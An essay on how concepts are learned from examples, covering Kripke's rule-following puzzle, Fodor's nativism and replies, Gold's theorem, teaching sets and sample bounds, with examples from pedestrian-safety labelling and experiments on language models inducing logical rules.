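Quus differs from plus from 57 onward, much as grue differs from green after a certain date. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds it strange that Kripke called this scepticism new while drawing analogies with Quine, Goodman and Hume. But Goodman took it for granted that "green" and "grue" each mean something definite, and asked which of them to use in predictions. Kripke's sceptic knows everything about your past behaviour and thoughts, and still denies that you meant one function rather than the other. If he is right, the teacher had no determinate rule for the pupil to guess.

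The philosopher David Lewis replied with a version of natural similarity, arguing that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others. When a person's usage fits both addition and quaddition, he held, the greater naturalness of addition helps make it the function she means. This answers the sceptic if such differences exist, which is a large assumption.

Kripke's "sceptical solution" concedes that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means addition by "plus", and describes when other people may assert that she does. They may do so once her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they may withdraw the assertion if she starts answering 5. On this view, a person considered alone cannot be right or wrong about "plus". Wright (1984) accepts, at least as a framework for reading Wittgenstein, that agreement in a community can restore a thinner kind of correctness.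 But he thinks a community is no better able than a lone speaker to establish a meaning that settles new cases independently of anyone's verdict. A community can also share a mistake. For example, a team labelling training data may agree that a person in a mascot costume is not a pedestrian, and a car trained on those labels could hit that person.

Other critics, including John McDowell, object that Kripke overlooks what Wittgenstein says directly after stating the paradox. Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding and concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation of it. Someone who follows a signpost has usually learned to react to signposts in a certain way, and there is an established custom of using them. If you ask for his reasons, he soon runs out and can only reply that this is what he does. These critics seem to have the better reading of the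 text. Their reading denies that people need the fact Kripke's sceptic demands before they can follow a rule, though it does not supply that fact.

*Bring Me an Apple!* (Valeri, 2025) explains how much this account relies on training. Wittgenstein's word for it, *Abrichtung*, is the ordinary German word for training animals. The teacher gives examples, encourages, corrects and holds the pupil back, but training also depends on the pupil's natural reactions. For example, a child looks where an adult points, while a cat looks at the finger. If a child confidently insists that 2 + 2 is 7 whatever anyone does, there may be no way to teach her addition. Valeri adds that training is only the foundation. A person who has learned to obey the order "Bring me an apple!" may later have to consider whether a glass apple would do, and people learn to judge some things, such as who painted a picture, only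 through long experience.

Wittgenstein insists that a teacher who relies on examples and practice conveys as much of the rule as she knows herself. He adds that people who share a language must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions, just as measuring depends partly on people getting much the same results. Some writers now apply these ideas to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A network does receive something like this training, since the loss function corrects its answers, but it may lack the natural reactions that lead nearly every child to write 1002 after 1000. Engineers therefore have to test for agreement that a schoolteacher can largely take for granted.

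### What the learner must already have

Jerry Fodor claimed in 1975 that the only known way to learn a concept from examples is to form hypotheses and test them. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate this with a familiar kind of experiment in which people see objects of various sizes and colours and have to find out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. To discover this, a learner must test that hypothesis, and she cannot do so unless she can already think SMALL OR RED. According to Fodor, she has therefore gained a belief about the word "dax" but no new concept.

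A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules she can consider. If Fodor is right, examples only help her choose within it. Rule and Piantadosi point out that Fodor's argument also applies to neural networks. The arrangement of the units determines which functions a network can compute, and training selects one of them. Fodor also defended Augustine against Wittgenstein's criticism, because he thought that a child does have an inner language before learning to speak.

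In 1981 Fodor argued that most concepts are not built from simpler ones, because attempts to define words had nearly all failed, except for technical terms such as "prime number". Learners therefore cannot assemble most concepts from parts, and he concluded that nearly all concepts, including CARBURETOR, are innate and merely triggered by experience. He added that he was not convinced himself. In 2008 he dropped the claim about definitions and went further. He argued that anyone who can think of a thing as green or triangular already has the concept GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, so nobody can learn even a complex concept by testing hypotheses. He accepted that people learn a stereotype from examples, and supposed that the brain then produces the concept by some process that is not learning.

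In reply, Rule and Piantadosi first argue that the human mind is Turing-universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If concepts are computations, a person's theoretical hypothesis space already contains every possible concept, so learning cannot enlarge it. Real people, however, have limited memories. Someone who can combine at most five symbols at once cannot consider a concept that takes six. But if she learns two groups of three symbols and names each group, she can express the concept with two symbols. Fodor knew about such limits and set them aside as theoretically uninteresting.

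In the second part, they dispute the claim that most concepts have no parts. A letter in a computer file is made of bits, though not of smaller letters. DOG may likewise consist of simpler computations even if it has no definition in terms of other concepts. They argue that it must have some internal structure, because otherwise the mind could not tell it from CAT.

The third part replaces the question whether someone possesses a concept with the question how far she does. Let T(c) be the information needed to specify concept c, and R(c) the information that the learner still has to get from the environment in order to represent it. Then:

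degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

They explain this with word processors that can display the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits. A user can type the book into any of them, but some have extra buttons that insert parts of it. With one button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to supply their order, which takes log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits.

| Word processor | R: bits the user must supply | T − R |
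|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0 |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | about 534,600 |
| A button for each chapter | about 57 | about 586,900 |
| One button for the whole book | almost 0 | about 587,000 |

Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the sentence buttons, but they seem to have used a natural logarithm there and a base-2 logarithm for the chapters. With base 2 throughout, the program possesses 91% of the book, not 94%, which doesn't affect their argument. On their measure, learning a concept means lowering R, but a learner's assumptions can make R larger than T. They suggest that this happens with relativity, because people naturally think of time and space as Newton did.

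The reply works against the 1981 argument, which needed concepts to have no internal structure. The point about memory is also strong, since learning two concepts can bring a third within reach that the learner could not have considered before. The reply is weaker against the 2008 argument. Rule and Piantadosi concede that their point about structure does not defeat it, and they promise a fuller response in their closing discussion, but that discussion never mentions the argument by name. It does claim that any change in how probable a hypothesis is counts as partly acquiring the concept. Fodor regards what they call learning a concept as settling on a belief, and he would answer that the keyboard could produce *The Hobbit* from the start and that the buttons only made it easier.

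This disagreement is partly about the word "possess". In the sense that makes Fodor's conclusion true, a keyboard possesses every book that anyone will ever write, and possession of that kind seems to matter little to a teacher. The psychologist Susan Carey called it "unproblematic, but empty". The graded measure is more useful, but it covers only how easily a learner can bring a representation to mind, not how well the learner can use it. Someone who can recite the definition of a safe distance may still misjudge one on the road. The measure also depends on the language used to specify the concept, which is Goodman's problem again. Rule and Piantadosi answer that changing the language changes T by at most a constant, but for a simple concept the constant could be larger than T itself.

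In some accounts of learning, the learner doesn't have to state a concept in order to test it. Rule and Piantadosi describe one by Weiskopf, in which a person starts with a description such as THE THING I HAD FOR LUNCH and replaces it with a new mental symbol, which then stands for sandwiches in general. This is a plausible way to begin, but the learner still has to extend the symbol from one lunch to all other sandwiches.

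### Definitions and distinctions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has proposed a notation for this step. Let Ω be the set of all possible objects, and let E be the environment, the part of Ω that the learner expects to meet. The teacher supplies a set of examples S, and the learner extends it to a natural category within E, which Armstrong writes S_E:

S ⊂ S_E ⊂ E ⊂ Ω

Armstrong contrasts this ostensive definition with what he calls a distinction. For a category T within E, the distinction d_{T,E} is 1 for everything in T and 0 for everything else in E. It does not classify objects outside E. Plato supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds, which was a good enough distinction in Athens until Diogenes brought in a plucked chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails". Armstrong thinks Plato could see at once that the chicken was not human because he already had an ostensive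 definition of "human", which he used to repair the distinction.

Suppose the only dogs a child has met are small and black, and she has met no other small black things. "Small and black" is then enough to tell dogs from everything else in her environment. In the wider world, she meets white poodles and black rocks. She will count the poodles as dogs if she extends the category, but the rocks if she extends the distinction. Armstrong thinks neural networks commonly fail in new environments because they extend a distinction they have learned when people wanted them to extend the category. He sees the same mistake in judging factories by the weight of the nails they make. Weight may separate productive factories from unproductive ones until managers learn about the measure and start making heavier nails.

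The contrast is useful, but it depends on there being one natural way to extend the examples. Armstrong says he is presuming this and that there could be many candidates. Goodman argued that the examples give no basis for choosing between them. Distinctions raise a similar difficulty. In the child's first environment, "small and black" and "barks" sort everything identically, so they are the same distinction there, yet they give opposite answers about a black rock. How she classifies the rock depends on which procedure she uses. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal observed that a teacher also conveys something by what she does not point at. A child who has seen an adult point to a dog and ignore the black rocks beside it has a reason to leave rocks out of the concept.

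Armstrong also claims that a learner who extends a concept in stages may reach a different concept from one who extends it all at once. Let E1 contain small black dogs, wolves and Saint Bernards, and let E2 contain all kinds of dogs and other animals. A learner who starts with the small black dogs might extend the concept in E1 to include both the wolves and the Saint Bernards. If she then uses this category as her new set of examples, she may arrive in E2 at the concept dog-or-wolf, which is (S_{E1})_{E2}. If she went straight from the small black dogs to E2, she might instead arrive at the concept dog, which is S_{E2}. Another commenter found the general claim plausible but was not persuaded by the dog example, and could not think of a more intuitive one.

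Suppose a learner has two examples of unsafe passes, in which a car passed someone on foot at 0.2 and 0.4 metres. She draws the line between unsafe and safe at the widest gap in the distances she has seen that doesn't separate her examples. Her first environment also contains passes at 0.8 and 1.8 metres. The widest gap lies between those two, so she counts 0.8 as unsafe. Her second environment contains passes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.8 metres. If she goes there directly with her original two examples, the widest gap is between 0.4 and 0.8, so she counts only the first two passes as unsafe. If she visits the first environment beforehand, 0.8 is already one of her unsafe examples, and a line between 0.4 and 0.8 would separate it from the others. The next widest gap is between 1.4 and 1.7, so she counts six of the eight passes as unsafe.

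The results differ because the learner treated her own guess about 0.8 metres as if the teacher had told her. Engineers run the same risk when they add a network's own outputs to its training data. Judging each new case from the original examples alone would avoid this, but it would not guarantee a better answer. Here that method classifies a pass at 0.8 metres as safe, and most pedestrians would disagree.

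Armstrong suggests that learners do better when they can fit examples into what they already know. Someone who has never met a dog but knows about other animals will expect a dog to move, change its posture and be the same dog tomorrow. If somebody tells her that larger dogs are more aggressive, she can accept it without meeting any. A program might likewise learn from videos of many animals that they change their poses, and then recognise the same kind of dog in two photographs taken from very different angles. Engineers could also state some of this knowledge directly, such as that dogs are animals. A learner who knew that much would have a good reason not to count the black rocks.

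## Choosing examples that settle the concept

Knowing that dogs are animals helps the child because it eliminates some possible rules before she sees any examples. A learner without such limits can always find a rule like grue that fits every example so far. If only a few rules are possible to begin with, examples can eliminate all but one, and a teacher who chooses examples well may need very few.

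### Eliminating candidates

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines devices that may each have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. There are sixteen possible devices. Four digits in that order describe each one, so 1001 has a trigger and a charge but no gate or shield. The learner has to find out which devices belong to a certain category, and knows that the criterion is one of these six:

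- A: trigger and charge
- B: (trigger or gate) and charge
- C: trigger and no shield
- D: (trigger or gate) and no shield
- E: charge and no shield
- F: at least two of trigger, gate and charge

The learner starts with all six and crosses out any criterion that gives the wrong label for a device the teacher has labelled.

| Device | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0010, 0011, 0110, 1010 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
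| 1001, 1101 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0001 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 0100 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 0101 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0111 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 1000 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1011 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 1100 | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1110 | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 1111 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

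All six criteria agree on the seven devices in the top two rows, so a teacher could label all seven without eliminating anything. But the three devices 0101, 1011 and 1100 identify any of the six, because each criterion gives them a different pattern of labels. If the labels are no, yes and no, only A fits. Two devices could never be enough, since two yes-or-no labels have only four patterns. (Wu gives a set of six devices that works, and does not claim that it is the smallest.)

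Once the learner has settled on A, it can label the other thirteen devices correctly without having seen them. But suppose somebody adds a seventh criterion to the list, "trigger and charge but no gate". It gives the same labels as A for all three chosen devices, so they no longer single out A. The device 1101, which was useless before, now distinguishes the two criteria. How informative an example is depends on which criteria the learner is considering, and a teacher who is mistaken about them will choose the wrong examples.

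Outside puzzles like this one, the teacher isn't given a list of rival rules. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, point out that a set of pictures labelled "kitchen" may fit "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff" equally well. They conclude that the set would have to include outdoor kitchens, and kitchens with different lighting, shapes and materials. In effect, they think of rival rules and look for pictures that would eliminate them.

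### How many random examples are enough

A teacher who cannot list the rival criteria can instead use many random examples. Suppose B is the right criterion and each example is equally likely to be any of the sixteen devices. B and F differ only on 1100 and 1110, so a random example fails to eliminate F with probability 14/16. After 20 examples, F is still a candidate with probability (14/16)²⁰, or about 7%.

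The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let |H| be the number of rules the learner can consider, and call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of all cases wrong. A bad rule fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this probability below a tolerated chance of failure δ, it is enough that

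m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no features and the rule is a conjunction, which requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest. There are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 20 × (21.97 + 3.00), or about 500 examples. A learner that finds any conjunction fitting 500 random examples then has at least a 95% chance of being right about at least 95% of cases.

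If the learner allows every possible rule over the 20 features, the bound rises to about 14.5 million examples, although there are only about a million different cases. This learner has to see nearly all of them, because it cannot infer the remaining labels from those it has seen. The bound isn't much help with neural networks either. A network with a million 32-bit weights has so many possible settings that the bound is about 440 million examples. Networks often generalise well from far fewer, so the number of settings cannot be the most important factor, and inductive bias is presumably a large part of the explanation.

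The theorem, as Wortman Vaughan (2011) states it, holds regardless of how common each kind of case is. It assumes that the right rule belongs to a known finite class, that this rule produced all the labels, and that the learner finds a rule that fits them. It also assumes that later cases come from the same source as the examples, with no distribution shift, and this assumption is the most likely to fail on the road. Even if it holds, the errors may all fall on the same people. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in the recordings, a rule that is wrong about every one of them can still be right 95% of the time.

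### Guessing a rule from four numbers

People often settle on a rule after far fewer than 500 examples, and without any negative ones. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people numbers that a hidden program accepted, and asked them to rate how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers about equally, and numbers such as 8 and 17 slightly higher. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted the powers of two and nothing else, although "even numbers" also fits those examples.

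Tenenbaum's explanation is that people treat the examples as a random sample from the concept. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100, and it would be a strange coincidence if four drawn at random were all powers of two. If h is a hypothesis with |h| members, the probability of drawing a particular series of n examples from it is

p(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that h contains them all. There are six powers of two in the range if one leaves out 1. The four examples therefore favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. After 16 alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle, because smaller hypotheses that fit the examples do better, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

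Size cannot be the whole explanation. The hypothesis "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has only four members, so the examples favor it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People still reject it because it was implausible before they saw the examples. Tenenbaum's model excludes it. The model's 5,083 hypotheses are the intervals between 1 and 100 and familiar properties such as being prime or a multiple of ten. This builds in a preference for natural rules over contrived ones without answering Goodman's question of what justifies it.

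The model also predicts when people will go by similarity instead of a rule. After the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, many intervals of about the same size fit, and none is much more probable than the others. The model averages over them, so its confidence falls gradually with distance from the examples, as people's ratings did. Tenenbaum concludes that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum, which would mean that the classical and exemplar theories each describe part of what one learner does. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always chose the smallest hypothesis. This is limited evidence for a theory of concepts, because the experiment had only eight participants and the model had two adjustable parameters. But the model did even better in another experiment, in which people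 who heard three dalmatians called "blickets" tended to apply the word only to dalmatians.

The size principle depends on how the examples were collected. Suppose somebody draws four numbers at random from 1 to 100, gets 16, 8, 2 and 64, and runs the program on each, and it accepts all four. Both hypotheses predict these labels with certainty, so the advantage of 4,800 to 1 disappears. Engineers who record whatever traffic they meet and label it afterwards are collecting examples this way, so a learner should not apply the size principle to their recordings.

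### Positive examples alone

Random examples can make a rule very probable without proving it. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked when a learner is guaranteed to reach the right rule if it receives only positive examples, in any order. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the result for languages, which Gold treated as sets of sentences. The learner receives sentences of the language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. Every sentence of the language appears eventually. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds with every language in the class and every order of presentation.

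Positive examples cannot rule out a concept that contains the right one. Every device that satisfies A also satisfies B, and every device that satisfies B also satisfies F, so if A is right, no number of positive examples will eliminate B or F. In the terminology of *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016), A has no positive teaching set. The learner can still succeed by guessing the smallest criterion that fits the examples and moving to a larger one only when a new example doesn't fit.

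Gold proved that for some infinite classes, every strategy fails, including this one. Suppose a learner sees only safe passes, at speeds in whole kilometres per hour. The possible rules are "safe at up to 1 km/h", "safe at up to 2 km/h" and so on without end, together with "safe at any speed". If the right rule is "any speed", a learner that always guesses the smallest rule that fits will keep raising the limit and never reach it. If the learner instead jumps to "any speed" at some point and the real limit is 30 km/h, no safe pass will contradict that guess.

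A more sophisticated learner has the same problem. A teacher could show passes at 1 km/h until the learner guesses a limit of 1, then add passes at 2 km/h until it guesses a limit of 2, and so on. If the learner guesses each new limit, its guesses never stop changing, even though it is receiving a complete set of examples of "any speed". If it fails to guess some limit, the teacher keeps showing passes within that limit forever, and the learner never gets it right.

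One negative example would solve the problem. The learner can guess "any speed" until it sees an unsafe pass, say at 40 km/h. Only 39 limits then remain, and further labels eliminate the wrong ones. With labels of both kinds, a learner can work through any list of possible rules and always guess the first one that fits. Achille and Soatto recount Gold's proof that no other method is faster for every concept, but they call this method "utterly useless in practice" because of the time and memory it needs.

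In 1980 Dana Angluin gave the exact condition for learning from positive examples. Each language in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its sentences that is not wholly contained in any smaller language in the class that lies inside it, and the learner must have a way to find that set. "Any speed" has no tell-tale, because every finite set of speeds falls under some limit. If the learner knows that no limit is above 130 km/h, one safe pass at 131 is enough to identify "any speed". *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out that even the class of all regular languages, which machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, fails the condition. The same difficulty affects the detection of false statements by language models. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), learning to detect them from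 correct statements alone is as hard as Gold's problem, but it is always possible, within the paper's mathematical model, if the detector also receives false statements labelled as such.

Johnson shows that Gold's theorem doesn't support the conclusion some writers have drawn from it, that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. Others draw the same conclusion from the limited evidence children hear. Gold required the learner to succeed with every order of presentation, and set no time limit. A child has to succeed only in normal surroundings, but must do so within a few years, and the language they learn may be only approximately right. The theorem does apply to all learners, though, and Johnson corrects critics who thought that a learner with better biases could escape it. The theorem also doesn't depend on the languages being complicated. An infinite class of languages is easy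 to learn if no two of them share a sentence.

An engineer who collects only recordings of good driving is rather like Gold's learner. A thousand safe passes, none above 30 km/h, may reflect a limit or just a street where nobody drives faster. So she also needs unsafe examples, which she can get from simulation or a test track. Even with both kinds, a learner that has arrived at the right rule may be unable to confirm it, because the next example could always refute it. Achille and Soatto conclude that an outside observer generally has to keep checking.

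### Near misses and questions

Some negative examples are much more useful than others. A teapot is not an e-bike, but seeing one teaches a learner almost nothing about e-bikes. Around 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston called a negative example a "near miss" if it differs from a positive one in a single important respect. In *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts*, ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki define an e-bike as a bicycle that contains a battery. They use three examples: a bicycle with a battery (yes), a bicycle with a basket (no) and a car with a battery (no). Each negative example meets only one of the two conditions.

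In a simple logical language, where descriptions can only use "and" and "contains some", the e-bike definition is the only one that fits all three examples, so they form a finite characterisation of the concept. In a language that also has "not", "a bicycle that does not contain a basket" also fits them. Ten Cate and colleagues classify a range of these languages. In the simplest, a program can quickly compute a sufficient set of examples for any concept. In a language with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all", there are concepts that no finite set of examples can identify. Background knowledge can partly solve this problem. To teach "red cat" in a language with "not", a teacher would have to show a red cat that is also a dog, unless the learner already knows that no such animal exists.

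Near misses also reduce the number of examples needed. To learn a conjunction over 20 features, a learner can start with one positive example, change one feature at a time and ask for a label each time. If the label changes to "no", the rule depends on that feature; otherwise it doesn't. After 21 labels the learner knows the rule exactly, whereas 500 random examples would probably have given it a rule that is right 95% of the time. A teacher who already knows the rule needs even fewer examples. If the rule depends on three features, five examples are enough. Two positive examples that differ in the other 17 features show that those don't matter, and three near misses show that the remaining three do. All this assumes that the rule is a conjunction and that somebody has a positive example to start from.

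*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) compares examples chosen at random, by the learner and by a teacher, for a rule with a single threshold. Suppose the learner knows that a pass becomes safe at some distance between 0 and 3.2 metres, and wants to find that distance to within 0.1 metres. If the examples are passes at random distances, the learner needs about 60 on average. If the learner can choose which distances to ask about, it can start with 1.6 metres, then ask about the middle of the remaining range each time, and finish after five questions. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 1.5 metres needs only two examples, an unsafe pass at 1.45 metres and a safe one at 1.55.

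A rule's teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that identifies it. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) objects that this classic definition assumes a learner that keeps track of every rule consistent with the examples. Training instead leaves a neural network with one setting of its weights, and the smallest useful set of examples depends on how training selects that setting. If a network sees only the passes at 1.45 and 1.55 metres, it can separate them by any difference between the two recordings, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

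A learner also has to know which questions to ask. Wu describes two copies of a learner that can each request sixteen labels for the devices. One asks about every device once and identifies the criterion. The other keeps asking about 0000, gets "no" sixteen times, and eliminates nothing. Both would have drawn the right conclusion from a good set of examples. In practice, a program may also invent cases that people cannot judge. If it generates an image halfway between a pedestrian and a lamp post and asks which it is, the answer will be little better than a guess.

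### When judges disagree

So far all the labels have been right. Johnson notes that Gold did not consider examples from outside the target language, and the bound for random examples also assumes correct labels. Real labels contain mistakes, as Mozumder and colleagues found when they checked photographs labelled for wavy hair. A single wrong label can lead a learner who works by elimination to the wrong criterion. Suppose the criterion for the devices is A, and somebody mislabels 0101 as "yes". The labels for the three chosen devices are then yes, yes and no, so the learner eliminates A and adopts B. If the teacher also labels 0111, correctly, as "no", none of the six criteria fits, and the learner knows that something is wrong but not which label is mistaken.

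Teachers can reduce such mistakes by asking several people. If each person is right 90% of the time, one person labels all three devices correctly with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. With a majority vote among three people, each label is right 97.2% of the time, and all three labels are right about 92% of the time. This works only if people err independently, so it does not help with shared mistakes like the one about the mascot costume.

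People may also disagree because they have different concepts. Suppose three judges label the devices without mistakes, but one follows A, another C and the third E. Only 1001 and 1101, which have a trigger, a charge and no shield, get a "yes" from at least two judges. The majority labels therefore fit a criterion that none of the judges holds and that isn't among the six candidates, so a learner given all sixteen majority labels will eliminate every candidate. Someone who looks at each judge's labels separately can find all three criteria, so it is better to keep the individual labels than only the majority verdict. Somebody can then decide which concept the system should learn, or have it treat the disputed cases with caution.

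### A procedure for choosing examples

An engineer who has to teach a car what a safe pass is could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the intended rule as far as possible, then every rival that fits the recordings collected so far. Include accidental ones, such as "safe if the sun is shining". People who didn't make the recordings are likely to think of others.
2. For each pair of rules, look for a case that they would label differently. If all the recorded passes at less than a metre were also fast, for example, find or stage a slow one.
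3. Add near misses. Keep the street and the pedestrian the same and change only the distance, then only the speed. Also change things that should make no difference, such as the pedestrian's clothes.
4. Have at least three people label each case separately, and discuss the cases on which they disagree before using them in training.
5. Cross out the rules that the labels refute. If none is left, either the list was incomplete or the labels are inconsistent. If several are left, go back to step 2.
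6. Set aside a random sample of recordings from the streets where the car will drive, and use it only for testing. The chosen examples are deliberately unusual, so they cannot show how often the system will be wrong in ordinary traffic. About 60 random cases without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. This takes fewer cases than the 500 for learning a conjunction because the test concerns a single, finished system.
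7. Repeat the procedure when the car moves to new streets, because rules that agreed on every case in the old ones may disagree there.

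## Do current systems pick up a new concept from a few examples?

Even well-chosen examples only help if the learner can work out a rule from them. A large language model doing in-context learning often has only a few dozen labelled examples. Researchers use made-up concepts to test whether a model can find the rule, since it may already know any concept that people have written about.

### An invented adjective

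Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues had run on people in 2016. Participants saw a set of one to five objects, which came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, and marked the ones they thought were "wudsy". They then saw the correct answers. Each list had 25 sets, with about 75 objects in all, and about 22 people worked through each list. For the models, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman described the objects in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and put the earlier sets in the prompt with their correct labels.

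For 34 of the 112 rules, whether an object is wudsy depends only on the object itself. Such a rule may name one feature, such as "blue", or combine features with "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 rules are relational, as in "the only medium-sized object in its set" or "the same colour as a triangle", so an object can be wudsy in one set but not in another. Expressing these relational rules requires first-order logic, which has symbols for "every" and "some".

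The first experiment measured accuracy. These figures are for the last quarter of the objects, when the learner has seen most of the evidence:

| Learner | Rules about the object alone | Relational rules |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 70.9% |

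Three of the models beat the average person on rules about single objects. The relational results are harder to interpret. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that had room for only 14 of the sets, scored within three points of GPT-4. A learner can perhaps get about 70% of these labels right just by noticing how often the answer is "no". If so, a score in the seventies is weak evidence that it found the rule.

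In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule each time before labelling the next set. On rules about single objects, 96.3% of its labels agreed with the rule it had just stated, so the stated rules probably reflect how it chose its labels. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of these rules. A wrong rule could still give most objects the correct label. When the true rule was "blue or green", for example, GPT-4 ended with "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which is wrong only about blue circles.

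GPT-4 never found a correct relational rule, and none of its final rules mentioned the other objects in the set. When the correct rule was "same color as another object", it answered "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and not green)", which fits 39% of the labels it had seen. It seems to have joined descriptions of objects that had been wudsy so far, much as an exemplar learner might. These models are now old, and newer ones often solve puzzles that require comparing objects, so they may not fail in this way.

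### Matching people's mistakes

A model can learn as many rules as people do and still learn them in a different way. The best earlier account of how people do this task was a Bayesian model with built-in logical primitives, such as "and", "not" and "every". It combines these into candidate rules, starts with a preference for short ones, and updates their probabilities after each label:

p(rule | labels) ∝ p(rule) × p(label 1 | rule) × p(label 2 | rule) × …

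Suppose that "blue" starts out three times as probable as "blue or small", and that a label follows the rule 90% of the time and is otherwise a coin toss. A small green object is then labelled wudsy. This label has a probability of 0.05 if the rule is "blue" and 0.95 if it is "blue or small", so the odds shift from 3 to 1 in favour of "blue" to about 6 to 1 against it.

In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B a little further on people's answers, because the Bayesian model's settings had also been fitted to human data. They then compared the probability Gemma gave to "wudsy" for each object with the share of people who had called it wudsy, using lists of objects that Gemma had not seen. Gemma accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model did. A version of Gemma trained on the correct labels was more accurate but accounted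 for only 57.6%, so the close fit didn't come just from learning the rules. When the version trained on people's answers succeeded on a rule, it had usually made the same mistakes as people along the way. The Bayesian model learned more rules, but its answers while learning them often differed from people's.

Gemma had trained on all 112 rules, so it might have learned a separate method for each. The fourth experiment therefore left 20 rules out of the training, and Gemma fitted people's answers on those 20 about as well as before. But the training made almost no difference on two new rules about whether something has the majority or minority colour, an idea that none of the 112 rules uses. Even after training on the minority rule, Gemma accounted for only 22% of the variation in people's answers on the majority rule. Loo and colleagues think the training mostly changed how readily Gemma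 used concepts it already had.

The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a prompt can convey a new combination of familiar features, but little evidence that it can convey a concept with unfamiliar parts. Fodor would not count a new combination of familiar features as a new concept.

### Can symbolic models still explain the results?

Loo and colleagues conclude that neural networks should be taken seriously as models of human logical thought and may offer a new theory of it. They think it unlikely that the networks just implement the Bayesian model, though this is possible in principle, because Gemma fits people's answers better than that model does and the rules GPT-4 gives differ from the model's. They say they cannot tell whether the difference lies in the logical primitives, in the way of choosing between rules, or in both.

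A defender of symbolic models can object that the comparison favours Gemma. The further training adjusted about 2% of its weights, or more than 100 million, while the Bayesian model has far fewer adjustable settings. A model with so many settings could match people's answers without reasoning as they do. Testing Gemma on 20 rules left out of the training partly addresses this objection, but those rules were made from the same parts as the training rules.

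The defender can also point out that people and the Bayesian model both learned "same color as another object", while Gemma stayed near chance even after its extra training. People therefore seem to have used a concept that Gemma could not bring to the task. Loo and colleagues reply that people may often combine features too. The Bayesian model fits people much less well on relational rules than on the others, as one would expect if people weren't thinking in terms of "every" and "some". The participants' descriptions of their rules were too vague to check this directly.

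Finally, Gemma learned from human writing, which is full of words like "and", "or" and "every". It may have picked up there the same primitives that the Bayesian model starts with. That would show one way a learner can acquire logic, but it would not refute the symbolic account of reasoning.

In a newer proposal, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues combine the two approaches. A language model suggests rules, each as an English description with a short Python program. Running the program shows whether the rule fits the examples, and the method then weighs the candidates using Bayes' rule, favoring short descriptions. They tested it on 250 hidden procedures for changing one list of numbers into another. With only five suggestions at a time, it was far better at predicting which procedures people find hard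 than an earlier symbolic model that searched up to 500,000 programs.

The order of examples affects the combined model much as it affects people. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to think of numbers around 30, and stick to this even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same answer in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. But the combined model keeps only 70 candidates and revises them as examples arrive, so a candidate that scores well early can displace the others. The researchers cut the number of candidates to 20 to imitate people who had to remember other numbers at the same time. The model's first hypothesis then persisted more strongly, as it did in those people.

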